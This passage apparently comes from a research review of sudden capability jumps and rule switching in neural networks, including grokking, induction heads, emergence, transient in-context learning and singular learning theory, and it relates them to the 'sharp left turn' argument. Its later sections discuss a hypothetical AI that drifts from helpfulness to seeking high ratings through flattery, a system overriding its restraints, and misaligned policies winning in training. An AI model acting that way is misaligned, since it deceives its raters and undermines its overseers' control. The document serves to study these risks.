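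Chou and colleagues also re-examined an example from *Omnigrok* in which a network learns to recognise handwritten digits after a delay. *Omnigrok* produces the delay by multiplying the network's initial parameters by more than four and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Chou and colleagues found that the network's representations got worse during the delay. With ordinary settings, neither the deterioration nor the delay occurred. So a late jump in skill sometimes results from unusual training settings and would not occur in normal use.

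### Induction heads

Language models show sudden gains too. The earlier score for how much preceding text helps a model predict comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which followed 34 transformers through training. The score rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which for large models is only 1 or 2% of the way through training. Before the rise, a model's error at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th. Afterwards, the difference remained at about 0.4 nats. A nat is a logarithmic unit of error, and a difference of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

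In the same period, the models formed induction heads. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use in a prediction. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that came next. Olsson and colleagues illustrate the effect with the opening of a Harry Potter novel. After the change, a model is much better at completing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

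Two interventions suggest that induction heads cause at least part of the gain. An induction head normally needs two layers, and one-layer models never show the gain. When the researchers altered the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models showed it, and deeper models showed it earlier. When they removed induction heads from small trained models, the models lost much of their ability to learn from context. For large models, the evidence is only correlational and rests on about 15 checkpoints per model, so other changes could have happened at the same time.

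In a simple enough setting, researchers can predict mathematically when such a head will appear. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that in a minimal version of the task, the training time before the head appears grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes it take about four times as long. No comparable formula covers the skills of a full-scale language model.

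### The sudden acquisition of grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found an internal change in BERT shortly before the matching gain in behaviour. BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In each of three training runs with different random starts, the loss dropped steeply around 20,000 to 30,000 steps into training. At the start of this drop, some attention heads abruptly specialised in grammatical relations, such as the link between an adjective and its noun. Soon afterwards, the model's scores rose on a test that pairs acceptable sentences with unacceptable ones, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

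The researchers then added a penalty that discouraged heads from attending to grammatically related words. A model trained with this penalty throughout scored 67% on the grammar test after 100,000 steps, compared with 74% for an ordinary model, and its scores never clearly jumped. Rewarding grammatical attention instead left the grammar score at 74% and made the model worse at filling in words. Across 25 other BERT models, those with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar. The specialised heads seem to be necessary for the jump, but their strength poorly predicts how good a model's grammar will be.

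Under the penalty, the model began to improve in another way after about 6,000 steps, relying more on distant words. When the researchers lifted the penalty well before this point, the grammatical heads still formed abruptly, but when they lifted it afterwards, the usual transition never happened. The results were worst when they lifted it in the middle of the change.

These results bear on Samin's suggestion that a new internal solution might bring a new goal with it. They show that solutions compete during training and that one can shut out another. But both solutions helped the model fill in hidden words, and the experiment had no second objective for the model to learn.

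Chen and colleagues also checked whether their choice of axes created the jumps. The jumps remained when they replaced the number of training steps with measures of how far the parameters had moved, and when they used continuous scores instead of right-or-wrong ones. They acknowledge that different training settings might have made the jumps disappear.

### Larger models and all-or-nothing scores

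Researchers have studied jumps with model size separately. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They argue that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. Whether an ability counts as emergent then depends largely on where a researcher draws the line between having it and lacking it.

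In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps are a "mirage" created by the choice of score. Suppose a test has 200 questions, each with a ten-token answer, and gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. The table shows what happens as per-token accuracy rises in equal steps.

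| Accuracy per token | Chance of a fully correct answer | Expected score out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 5.6 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 21.5 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 69.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 200 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 50 to 70% adds about five correct answers, while raising it from 80 to 100% adds almost 180. Someone who saw only the final scores would think that the smaller models weren't improving, even though their per-token accuracy was rising steadily.

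The jump in the final score can still matter in practice, since a ten-digit account number with nine correct digits is no use for sending money. But if a smoother score predicts the jump, developers could have anticipated it. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case from chess. Among language models, only large ones could find a checkmating move, but the models' ability to suggest legal moves had been improving steadily all along.

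The mirage explanation, which attributes jumps to the choice of score, does not account for every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers. A model with too few layers lacks a mechanism the task requires, so its failure does not depend on the score. The result does not show how many of the jumps on ordinary benchmarks have such a cause.

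### Luck between training runs

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) identify another source of apparent jumps. Every training run starts from a random seed, a number that determines the network's initial parameters, among other things. Most studies of scale train only one network of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds on two tasks. In one, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers.

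At many model sizes, some runs mostly failed and the rest mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs generally rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. On the other task, counting, performance jumped at a particular size with one seed and rose almost in a straight line with another.

Suppose the chance of success is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% at five successive model sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size might well see two failures followed by three successes, and conclude that the skill appears at the third size. In a second set of runs, the jump could easily appear at a different size.

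These experiments give some support to both sides of the dispute about emergence. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of runs when they scored answers with a continuous measure of error instead of exact matches, so an all-or-nothing score had not created the groups. They also found a real threshold in model size, where the first highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. But this threshold was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a study with one run per size would probably have overestimated it.

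They also tested two existing language models, the 0.5-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They reset parts of the final layers at random, 80 times for each mixture of training data, and then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored at about that level or better. The larger model did this consistently with only 10% exam questions.

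Much of this jump came from learning to answer in the required format. Under Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, some of the failing copies may already have been capable of answering questions, even though they could not do so in that format. The experiment is good evidence that chance affects when a skill shows up on a test, but weaker evidence about when a model gains the underlying knowledge.

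In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of variation over training time. They used Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints, and compared ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model sees the numbers from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some smaller models never did. Models learned the skill at different times in different runs, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

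The probability of the right answer typically stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The checkpoints were mostly 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the jump was fast compared with the whole run but not necessarily instantaneous.

Baherwani and colleagues then took attention patterns from a checkpoint just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it. Replacing the patterns in up to 16 attention heads recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier model could therefore already do the rest of the task, and performed worse because it lacked these few patterns. In an artificial task with a known correct pattern, the researchers nudged the model's attention towards that pattern from the start, and the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

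This is a small, concrete example of the mechanism researchers proposed in 2022 for a jump in general competence, in which one missing skill holds back several others. It makes the mechanism more believable for simple skills, but gives no reason to expect acquiring the missing skill to change what a system pursues.

### Steady progress across many tests

Sudden gains in single skills are compatible with steady overall progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists that model at 167.

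Epoch found that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its later estimate, with data up to the start of September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress therefore sped up in 2024 and has been roughly steady since, with no jump at any one model as distinct as the one in grokking.

Individual skills can change suddenly even when an index that averages them rises steadily. If a different one of 100 skills jumps from 0 to 100% each month, the average rises by one point a month. The index measures only competence, so a model that used the same abilities for a different purpose could get the same score.

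### What the studies measured

None of the training experiments above scored a network's goal separately from its competence, and none was designed to test networks in distinguishing situations, where a proxy goal leads to a worse result than the intended one. They therefore all fail the first two of the four conditions for testing the goal-failure claim directly, though they do better on the other two.

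| Study | Closely spaced checkpoints | Competence in an untrained domain |
|---|---|---|
| Power and colleagues | Yes | No, the held-out equations come from the same table |
| Nanda and colleagues | Yes | No, the held-out sums come from the same table |
| Chou and colleagues | Yes | No, the held-out examples are of the same kind |
| Olsson and colleagues | Only for small models | Partly, the heads also work on repeated random tokens |
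| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No, the test covers the grammar of the training language |
| Zhao and colleagues | No, they compare finished runs | Partly, the sums are longer than in training |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Yes | No, the tasks continue simple text patterns |

Wei and colleagues also define emergence by comparing models of different sizes, so their definition can't show when a change happened within a training run.

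In the grokking experiments on arithmetic, a proxy goal cannot diverge from the intended one. The held-out sums come from the same table as the training sums, and the network has no symbols for anything outside that table. Any rule that gets every sum right therefore gives the same answers as addition modulo 113 on every input the network can receive. A network that has only memorised its training sums fails on the others, but only because it lacks the skill. The next group of experiments, on ambiguous grammar rules, removes this limitation by using training data that fit more than one rule.

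The Harry Potter example comes closest to a distinguishing situation. "Repeat what followed last time" is a good rule for predicting repeated text, but it gives the wrong answer at "Mrs Potter". The model's error on that word rose as its general ability to use context improved. However, the model was being trained to predict this kind of text, so training would penalise any mistake there. A proxy that matters for the sharp left turn would be one that training had no opportunity to penalise.

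The long sums in Zhao and colleagues' experiment come closest to an untrained domain. One-layer models perfectly added numbers of the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer ones. They may have learned a rule that works only up to a certain length, or they may have learned to add but been unable to keep track of so many digits. A single accuracy score cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, the models did nothing competent on the long sums that an observer could interpret as pursuing another goal.

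These studies do support the idea that a flat score can hide a lot of change. The addition network was developing its method for thousands of epochs before its held-out score changed, and a BERT model reorganised its attention before its grammar scores rose. A bad score at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model is far from learning a skill, and a result from one training run may not hold for the next.

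If a change of goal had an internal precursor, that precursor might give earlier warning than test scores do, but developers would need to know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues found their measures by reverse-engineering a fully trained network. Chou and colleagues' measures are more general but still require correctly labelled examples from the relevant situations. A developer who had such examples for situations where a proxy goal diverges from the intended one could test the model's goal directly.

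## Experiments in which the training data fit two rules

All rules that correctly complete a modular arithmetic table give the same answers, but most training data also fit rules that disagree on new inputs. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos whose top-left pixel is always red. The network may have learned to name the animal in the photo, or it may equally have learned to name that animal when the pixel is red and the other animal when the pixel is yellow. Both rules fit every training photo, but they give opposite answers for every photo with a yellow top-left pixel.

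Researchers can measure how a network resolves this ambiguity by training it only on examples that fit two known rules, then testing it on examples where the rules disagree. The test examples work like the drone's courtyard flats, except that they separate two rules instead of two goals.

### Two ways to form a question

Many of these experiments train a network to form English questions, using data that McCoy, Frank and Linzen published in 2018 and 2020. The network must turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. The linear rule is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule, which English speakers follow, is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) illustrate the difference with two statements in *Sometimes I am a Tree*.

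| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? |
| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

In the first statement, the first auxiliary is also the main one, so both rules give the same question and the statement can appear in training. In the second, the clause "who doesn't sing" comes before the main verb and has its own auxiliary, so the two rules give different questions, and questions of this kind appear only in the test.

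The usual training set has 100,000 examples. In half of them, the network must turn a statement into a question, and in the other half it must copy a statement. Statements like the second one appear only in the copying half, so the network is trained to copy them but never to turn them into questions.

Researchers typically check only the first word of the answer. On the test sentences, a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, one that follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that guesses between the two auxiliaries scores about 50%. A score of zero therefore indicates that the network is following a consistent rule rather than guessing, a distinction that an ordinary accuracy test could not make.

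In a companion task, a network changes verbs from past to present tense. Given "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", it outputs "smiles" if it makes the verb agree with the subject, or "smile" if it makes the verb agree with the nearest noun.

### A late change of rule

Earlier studies had concluded that ordinary transformers follow the linear rule on these tasks, with test scores below 20%. Murty, Sharma and colleagues showed that those studies had stopped training too soon (*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, 2023). They trained transformers with between 2 and 10 layers for 300,000 steps, using ten random seeds for each depth. On question formation, the training loss levelled off at about 10,000 steps, but accuracy on the separating sentences kept rising long after that.

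When accuracy on familiar sentence types levelled off, average scores were still below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. With longer training, the averages reached about 80%, and several runs were almost perfect. Models of intermediate depth succeeded with most seeds, while the shallowest and deepest models rarely or never did, even though all of them reached a similar training loss.

Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, but describe the rise as gradual. Their main graph averages ten runs, so the curve would look gradual even if each run switched abruptly at a different time. The result shows that out-of-distribution behaviour changed greatly while training performance barely changed, but it is weaker evidence of how fast the change happens in a single network.

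A tree-shaped calculation combines words into phrases and phrases into sentences. How closely such a calculation could approximate a network's own helped predict which models would succeed, and the models of the best depth scored highest on this measure. The size of the parameters did not predict success, since it grew in successful and unsuccessful models alike. But the unsuccessful models also developed tree structures close to the correct grammar, so a network can contain roughly the right structure and still apply the wrong rule.

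*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that one network can contain both rules. Removing selected attention heads uncovered one subnetwork that followed the linear rule and another that followed the hierarchical rule. The two coexisted throughout training, even while the whole network mostly followed one rule. This coexistence ended when the researchers added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule.

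This complicates the "replaced" reading, in which a new solution takes over. In these networks, the late change looks more like a shift of control between two existing solutions. A test of an early checkpoint would correctly identify the rule the network was following at that point, but not the rule it would follow later.

The training objective also affects which rule a network learns. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives and found that only language modelling, which trains a network to predict every word from the words before it, consistently led to the hierarchical rule. Some of the other objectives score only the finished question, whereas language modelling also requires the network to predict the original statement, and knowledge of grammatical structure helps with that.

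### How data and chance select the rule

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis traced much of the outcome to the copying examples. They compared three training sets that had the same questions but different statements to copy. The first had no statements, the second had only statements with an extra clause at the end, and the third had only statements with a clause in the middle, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". They trained 50 seeds on each set, and every model scored 100% on the ordinary test.

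On the sentences that separate the two rules, no model followed the hierarchical rule unless the copying examples included clauses in the middle. With only such clauses in the copying examples, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule, even though copying never requires a network to choose an auxiliary. A developer who looked only at the question examples could not have told which rule the network would learn.

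The researchers then mixed the two kinds of statement in five different proportions. The runs that settled on a rule always ended at either 100% or 0% accuracy on the separating sentences. When 10% of the statements had their clause at the end, these runs settled on different rules depending on the random seed. In the runs that did not settle, accuracy on the separating sentences swung up and down for much of training, while training loss and ordinary test accuracy stayed steady.

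To measure these swings, Qin and colleagues tested each run every 2,000 steps and averaged the absolute change in accuracy between consecutive checkpoints. If a run scored 90, 10, 85, 15 and 80% at five consecutive checkpoints, the average change would be 72.5 points. A 300,000-step run that switched once from 0 to 100% would average only about 0.7 points, whether the switch took one interval or fifty. The measure therefore detects repeated reversals but cannot distinguish a sudden change from a slow one.

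The results also depended on the variety of sentence structures in the copying examples. With fewer than five structures, the models memorised how to treat each one and could not extend the rule to new ones. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, it reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. The same pattern appeared when the data favoured the linear rule, so more variety made the models follow one rule consistently, but not always the correct one.

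*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a more favourable effect of variety. Its models could solve a task either by learning an abstract rule or by learning which tokens usually fill which role. The test reversed the roles that tokens had in training. Models trained on two rules with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if each token's role had been completely predictable in training. Models with a larger vocabulary passed whether or not the roles had been predictable.

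Perhaps variety helps when it makes the unwanted rule harder to learn. A large vocabulary gives a network more token associations to memorise, whereas extra sentence structures do little to discourage "move the first auxiliary" if most of the data still favour it. Both experiments use artificial data, and Qin and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to larger models or to training on many tasks. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) brings the design closer to ordinary language with ambiguous and disambiguating versions of Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian and Japanese.

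### Solutions that appear and then fade

In the grammar experiments, longer training often brought out the rule the researchers wanted, but it can also remove a useful solution. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed this with in-context learning, the ability to use examples in a prompt without any change to the network's parameters.

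In one experiment, a network saw eight pictures of handwritten characters, each with a label, and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from a matching picture. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters. Both solutions gave the right answer on every training prompt.

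Singh, Chan and colleagues separated the two rules by relabelling the characters 0 or 1 at random for each test prompt, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose well above the 50% expected from guessing and later declined, while the training loss kept falling. They ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas an earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 and saw no decline. They describe the decline as gradual and warn that developers who watched only the training loss could miss it.

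The decline, which is roughly grokking in reverse, also occurred in deeper networks and with inputs taken from a language model's token representations. The researchers did not test full language models. A penalty on large parameters seemed to prevent the decline within the training times they tried.

### What takes over from in-context learning

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller version of the experiment, in which the later solution depended on the prompt as well as on memory. The network had only two layers, and each prompt contained two labelled characters followed by a third to label. After long training, the network chose the label it had memorised for the third character, but only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the label was absent, the network did barely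 better than chance.

One of their tests swaps the labels in the prompt. Suppose character X always had the label 24 in training and character Y always had 25. The test prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the network has to give the label of X. A network that learns from the prompt outputs 25, and one that relies on memory outputs 24. Early in training, the network mostly followed the prompt. Later it gave each answer half the time, and by the end it gave the memorized label every time. The two solutions coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

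The researchers located the change by combining parts of the network from different points in training. Behaviour hardly changed when they gave earlier checkpoints the final second layer. Freezing the first layer partway through training stopped behaviour from changing any further. The later solution had therefore kept the second layer's mechanism for copying a label and changed how the first layer determined which label was copied.

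Sharing this machinery also helped in-context learning to appear. Networks trained on data that only in-context learning could solve learned very slowly, but they learned quickly when the researchers gave them a second layer from a network that had finished training on the original data, even though that network had ended up relying on memory. So one solution can help another develop before replacing it.

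A small mathematical model reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning. The model has two mechanisms that share some parts and compete over others. One forms faster, but the other eventually reaches a slightly lower error. When the researchers removed that difference in final error, the faster mechanism persisted. This result suggested a change to the real training data. The prompt had originally contained a different drawing of the character to be labelled, so copying the label depended on an approximate match. When the researchers used exactly the same drawing in both places, in-context learning persisted, including in a 12-layer network.

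### Transience in a regression task

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a similar reversal in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using a task for which they could write down both solutions exactly. Each prompt contained pairs of inputs and outputs, related by a hidden set of weights plus some noise, and the network had to predict the next output. During training, the hidden weights came from a fixed list of *M* possibilities. A network could learn to estimate any weights from the prompt using ridge regression, or learn the list and work out which entry best explained the prompt.

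In a simplified example, every line passes through zero, and the training lines have slopes of only 1 or 3. A new line has a slope of 1.5, and the prompt shows that inputs of 1 and 2 give outputs of 1.5 and 3. For an input of 4, the correct output is 6. With the noise setting from the experiment, ridge regression predicts 5.85, while the method based on the list of training slopes uses a slope of 1 and predicts 4. On a training line with slope 1, the list-based method predicts exactly 4 and ridge regression predicts 3.90. Training therefore slightly favours the method that does much worse on new lines.

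The researchers varied *M* from 1 to 32,768 and also trained with an unlimited supply of new weights. The networks ended close to the method based on the list when *M* was 128 or less, and close to ridge regression when it was 362 or more. When *M* was between 16 and 128, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their error on new weights fell and later rose.

Carroll and colleagues explain this as a changing balance between simplicity and accuracy. Ridge regression works the same way however long the list is, while memorising a longer list takes a more complex solution. They argue that training first favours ridge regression because it is simpler, and later favours memorisation if the gain in accuracy is large enough. Their estimates of complexity broadly fit this account, though the estimate for the memorised solution stopped rising once there were more than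 32 possibilities, which may mean the networks had learned it only approximately. Their theory implies that networks should always switch from ridge regression to memorisation eventually, but with enough possibilities they never did during the experiments.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues instead that the general solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorised one. On this account, a network learning to memorise its training tasks passes through the simplified version first, and generalizes well at that stage because it has not yet fitted the details. If this is right, the network was never moving toward the general solution, and its good results on new tasks were a temporary side effect of learning to memorise.

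### Whether a rule can stand in for a goal

These experiments resemble the goal-failure claim partly in form, since two objectives can fit the same training data just as two grammatical rules can. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes this connection explicit with a one-dimensional version of the mouse-and-cheese example, in which "move right" and "go to the coin" lead to the same actions until someone moves the coin. It adds that researchers currently find out which behaviour training has selected only after training, and lists a theory that would predict this as an open problem.

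The results also make parts of Soares's argument more believable. Training performance alone did not determine which rule a network would follow in new cases. The rule sometimes depended on the random seed and sometimes on data from a different task. The experiments with labels and regression also show that a network can pass a test in situations that distinguish the two rules and fail it later, as the "replaced" reading requires, with no sign beforehand in its training loss.

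These results call for caution, partly because a wrong answer may reflect a missing skill. A network that moves the first auxiliary might be unable to find the main clause. Ahuja and colleagues found two subnetworks, which suggests that some networks have both abilities, but the models trained only on questions may never have learned the hierarchical rule in any form. The relabelled characters raise the same problem, because a network that falls back to guessing has lost an ability. The swapped labels are better evidence, because the network still gives a definite answer and consistently takes it from memory.

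The timing also differs from that of the sharp left turn. Networks in the grammar experiments already handled familiar sentences perfectly when their rule changed, and the change did not make them competent in a new domain. Samin's suggestion requires the goal to change while the system is becoming more capable. These studies show that behaviour in new cases can change separately from training performance, but they do not link the change to a jump in general ability.

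Later training also does not consistently favour the unwanted rule. Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule when a hierarchical grammar was the simplest explanation of the data, and failed to learn it in a case where a linear grammar was simpler. In the regression task, the memorised list had a small advantage in training error. What these results imply for goals depends on whether the intended goal is a simple and accurate explanation of an AI's training data.

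The experimenters could also correct most of these failures once they knew which two solutions to compare. They added examples that fit only one rule, penalised large parameters, or changed the pictures in the prompt. Developers of a general system could do the same for a proxy goal they had identified. They would have more trouble with a proxy that differed from the intended goal only in situations nobody had thought to test.

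A grammatical rule differs from a goal mainly in that it prescribes a single operation, whereas a goal can be pursued by many means. If roadworks closed its usual route, a drone trying to reach the addressee would look for another. A network that moves the first auxiliary has no outcome to pursue by other means and no reason to resist correction.

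## The mathematics of sudden switches between solutions

Carroll and colleagues explained the reversal in their regression networks as a changing balance between simplicity and accuracy. That explanation comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades. The theory gives a formula for how strongly the data favour one solution over another, and predicts that the favoured solution can change suddenly as data accumulate. If the formula held for real training, it could help predict when a network would switch from a simple proxy goal to a more complicated intended one, or the reverse.

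### A learner that considers every solution at once

The theory describes an idealised learner that follows Bayes' rule. A network in training has one set of parameter values at a time, but this learner assigns a probability to every possible set. Its probabilities before it has seen any data are called the prior. Each new example raises the probability of the sets that predicted it well and lowers the probability of the others. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

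After *n* examples, the posterior probability of a setting is proportional to its prior probability times *e*^(−*nL*), where *L* is the setting's average loss per example. The probability of a solution is the sum of the probabilities of all the settings close to it. One solution can be more probable than another because it fits the data better, or because more of the settings close to it fit almost as well.

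In a neural network, some solutions have far more such neighbours than others. If a unit's outgoing connection is zero, for example, its incoming connections can take any values without affecting the output. Models whose parameters can vary in this way are called singular, which gives the theory its name.

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure of this slack. It is based on the volume of settings near a solution that have a loss within a small tolerance *ε* of the solution's own. As *ε* shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε* to the power *λ*, where *λ* is the local learning coefficient.

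Suppose a model has only two parameters, *a* and *b*. If its loss is *a*² + *b*², the settings within the tolerance form a disc whose area is proportional to *ε*, so *λ* is 1 and halving the tolerance halves the area. If its loss is *a*²*b*⁴, then *λ* is ¼, and halving the tolerance leaves about 84% of the area. The second solution is simpler in the sense that it takes less precision to specify. Lau and colleagues describe *λ* as the number of extra bits of information needed to halve an error that is already small.

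In a model without slack, *λ* is half the number of parameters for every solution, so no solution is simpler than another by this measure. In a network, *λ* varies between solutions and also depends on the data. A solution with a low *λ* may not be one a person would call simple. "Go to the corner" is a short instruction in English, but we would have to measure whether a given network needs less precision to follow it than to follow "go to the cheese".

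### The free energy formula

The formula follows from a rough calculation. After *n* examples, a setting gets almost no weight if its loss exceeds the solution's by much more than 1/*n*. Nearly all the weight therefore comes from settings within a tolerance of about 1/*n*, and their volume is roughly 1/*n* to the power *λ*. Each of them has a weight of about exp(−*nL*). Multiplying the volume by the weight and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy, *F*:

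*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average loss per example, *λ* is its local learning coefficient, and log is the natural logarithm. The solution with the lower free energy is more probable, by a factor of about 22,000 if the difference is 10. The formula leaves out smaller terms, including the effect of the prior.

The two terms grow at very different rates. Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 examples, *n* increases a thousandfold while log *n* doubles. Simplicity can therefore outweigh a worse fit when data are scarce, but not once there are enough data.

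### The critical data size

Suppose one solution is simple and fits the data slightly worse, while another is complex and fits them better. Write Δ*L* for the difference in their losses and Δ*λ* for the difference in their learning coefficients, both as positive numbers. The two free energies are equal when *n*Δ*L* = Δ*λ* log *n*. Rearranging gives the critical data size, *n*∗:

*n*∗ / log *n*∗ = Δ*λ* / Δ*L*

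The simple solution is more probable below *n*∗ and the complex one above it.

For the drone, the simple solution might be "leave the parcel at the door nearest the road" and the complex one "find the addressee". Suppose the complexity gap is 200, and the simple solution has a loss of one on each flight to a courtyard flat and zero on all others. The loss gap is then the proportion of training flights that go to courtyard flats.

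| Training flights to courtyard flats | Loss gap | Critical data size | Courtyard flights by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | About 42,600 | About 2,100 |
| 0.5% | 0.005 | About 527,000 | About 2,600 |
| 0.05% | 0.0005 | About 6.3 million | About 3,100 |
| None | 0 | No switch at any size | None |

These numbers are illustrative. The loss gaps are invented, but the complexity gap is close to one that Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) estimated between two strategies in a small gridworld in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. The terms that the formula omits could also change where the switch occurs.

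The last column suggests that the number of distinguishing examples matters more than their share of the data. If courtyard flats become ten times rarer, the learner needs about twelve times as many flights in total, but only about a quarter more flights to courtyard flats. A developer who knew which situations to add could therefore make the switch happen much earlier with a few thousand examples.

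The switch is also sudden. In the first row, 100 flights before the critical size, the street-door rule is about 90 times as probable as the intended goal, and 100 flights after it, the ratio is reversed. Nothing unusual happens in the data during those 200 flights. Both free energies change smoothly, but the ratio of the two probabilities depends exponentially on the difference between them.

With no courtyard flats in training, the loss gap is zero, and the free energies differ only by Δ*λ* log *n*. After 42,600 flights this difference is about 2,130 in favour of the simpler goal, and further flights increase it. The learner becomes more confident about what to do at courtyard flats even though it has never seen one. This is bad only if the simpler goal is not the intended one, because the learner favours the simpler goal either way.

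### What the formula implies for goals

A zero loss gap matches the "revealed" failure, in which the proxy was there all along. No switch takes place, so there is no sudden event to notice during training. If training includes some situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, the formula predicts that the intended goal will eventually replace the proxy. A sudden switch could then be the moment when a system acquires the intended goal.

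A switch away from the intended goal is also possible, but the typical switch is to a more complex solution with a lower training loss, so the new goal would have to do better in training than the intended one. This could happen if the training signal is slightly wrong. Suppose human raters usually reward helpful answers but sometimes reward flattery. The model might first learn "be helpful" because it is simpler, and then switch to "get high ratings" once there are enough data to reveal that goal's small advantage. Its score on a test of goals would go from good to bad, as in the "replaced" failure, while its training score improved.

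The formula is much less informative about a system that overrides a restraint because breaking it has become worthwhile. This can happen without any change in the system's parameters, so there may be no switch between solutions. Nothing in the formula corresponds to Soares's argument that good reasoning gives a system practical reasons to resist its restraints.

The formula also doesn't treat goals differently from competence, since both are parts of a solution. A complicated skill that training rarely requires can lose to a shortcut, just as a complicated value can. To derive the goal-failure claim from the formula, one would have to show that the intended values are usually more complex than the skills, or that training tests them less thoroughly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe Soares's claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment only as a concerning possibility,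 and say that researchers still know little about how well different internal structures survive a change in the data.

### Why a worse policy might win

Elliott and colleagues extend the theory to reinforcement learning. They replace loss with regret, the amount by which a policy's average reward falls short of the best achievable, and count attempts at the task instead of examples. They argue that an early policy can work in a fundamentally different way from later ones, and can persist because it is simpler. This differs from what they describe as the usual view, that early policies are rough versions of later ones and that an agent that falls short of the best policy needs more computing power or a better training method.

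They apply this to alignment by supposing that the policy with the least regret is safe, and that any policy with more than some allowed amount of extra regret is misaligned. A misaligned policy can still be more probable if its learning coefficient is lower by more than *n*/log *n* times its extra regret. For a policy with an extra regret of 0.01, the required difference is about 11 after 10,000 attempts and about 724 after a million. More training increases the required difference, but no finite amount rules out such a policy.

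Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that differences in complexity could be large, because human values may involve many special rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions, whereas a rule of thumb that complies with them on most training inputs could be much simpler. In their example, developers write thousands of pages of specifications that single out one ideal way to behave, but training could still settle on a shortcut, even though the ideal behaviour has the lowest loss. They add that developers often compress a finished network to run it on a phone or a robot, which sacrifices some performance for simplicity and could make the problem worse.

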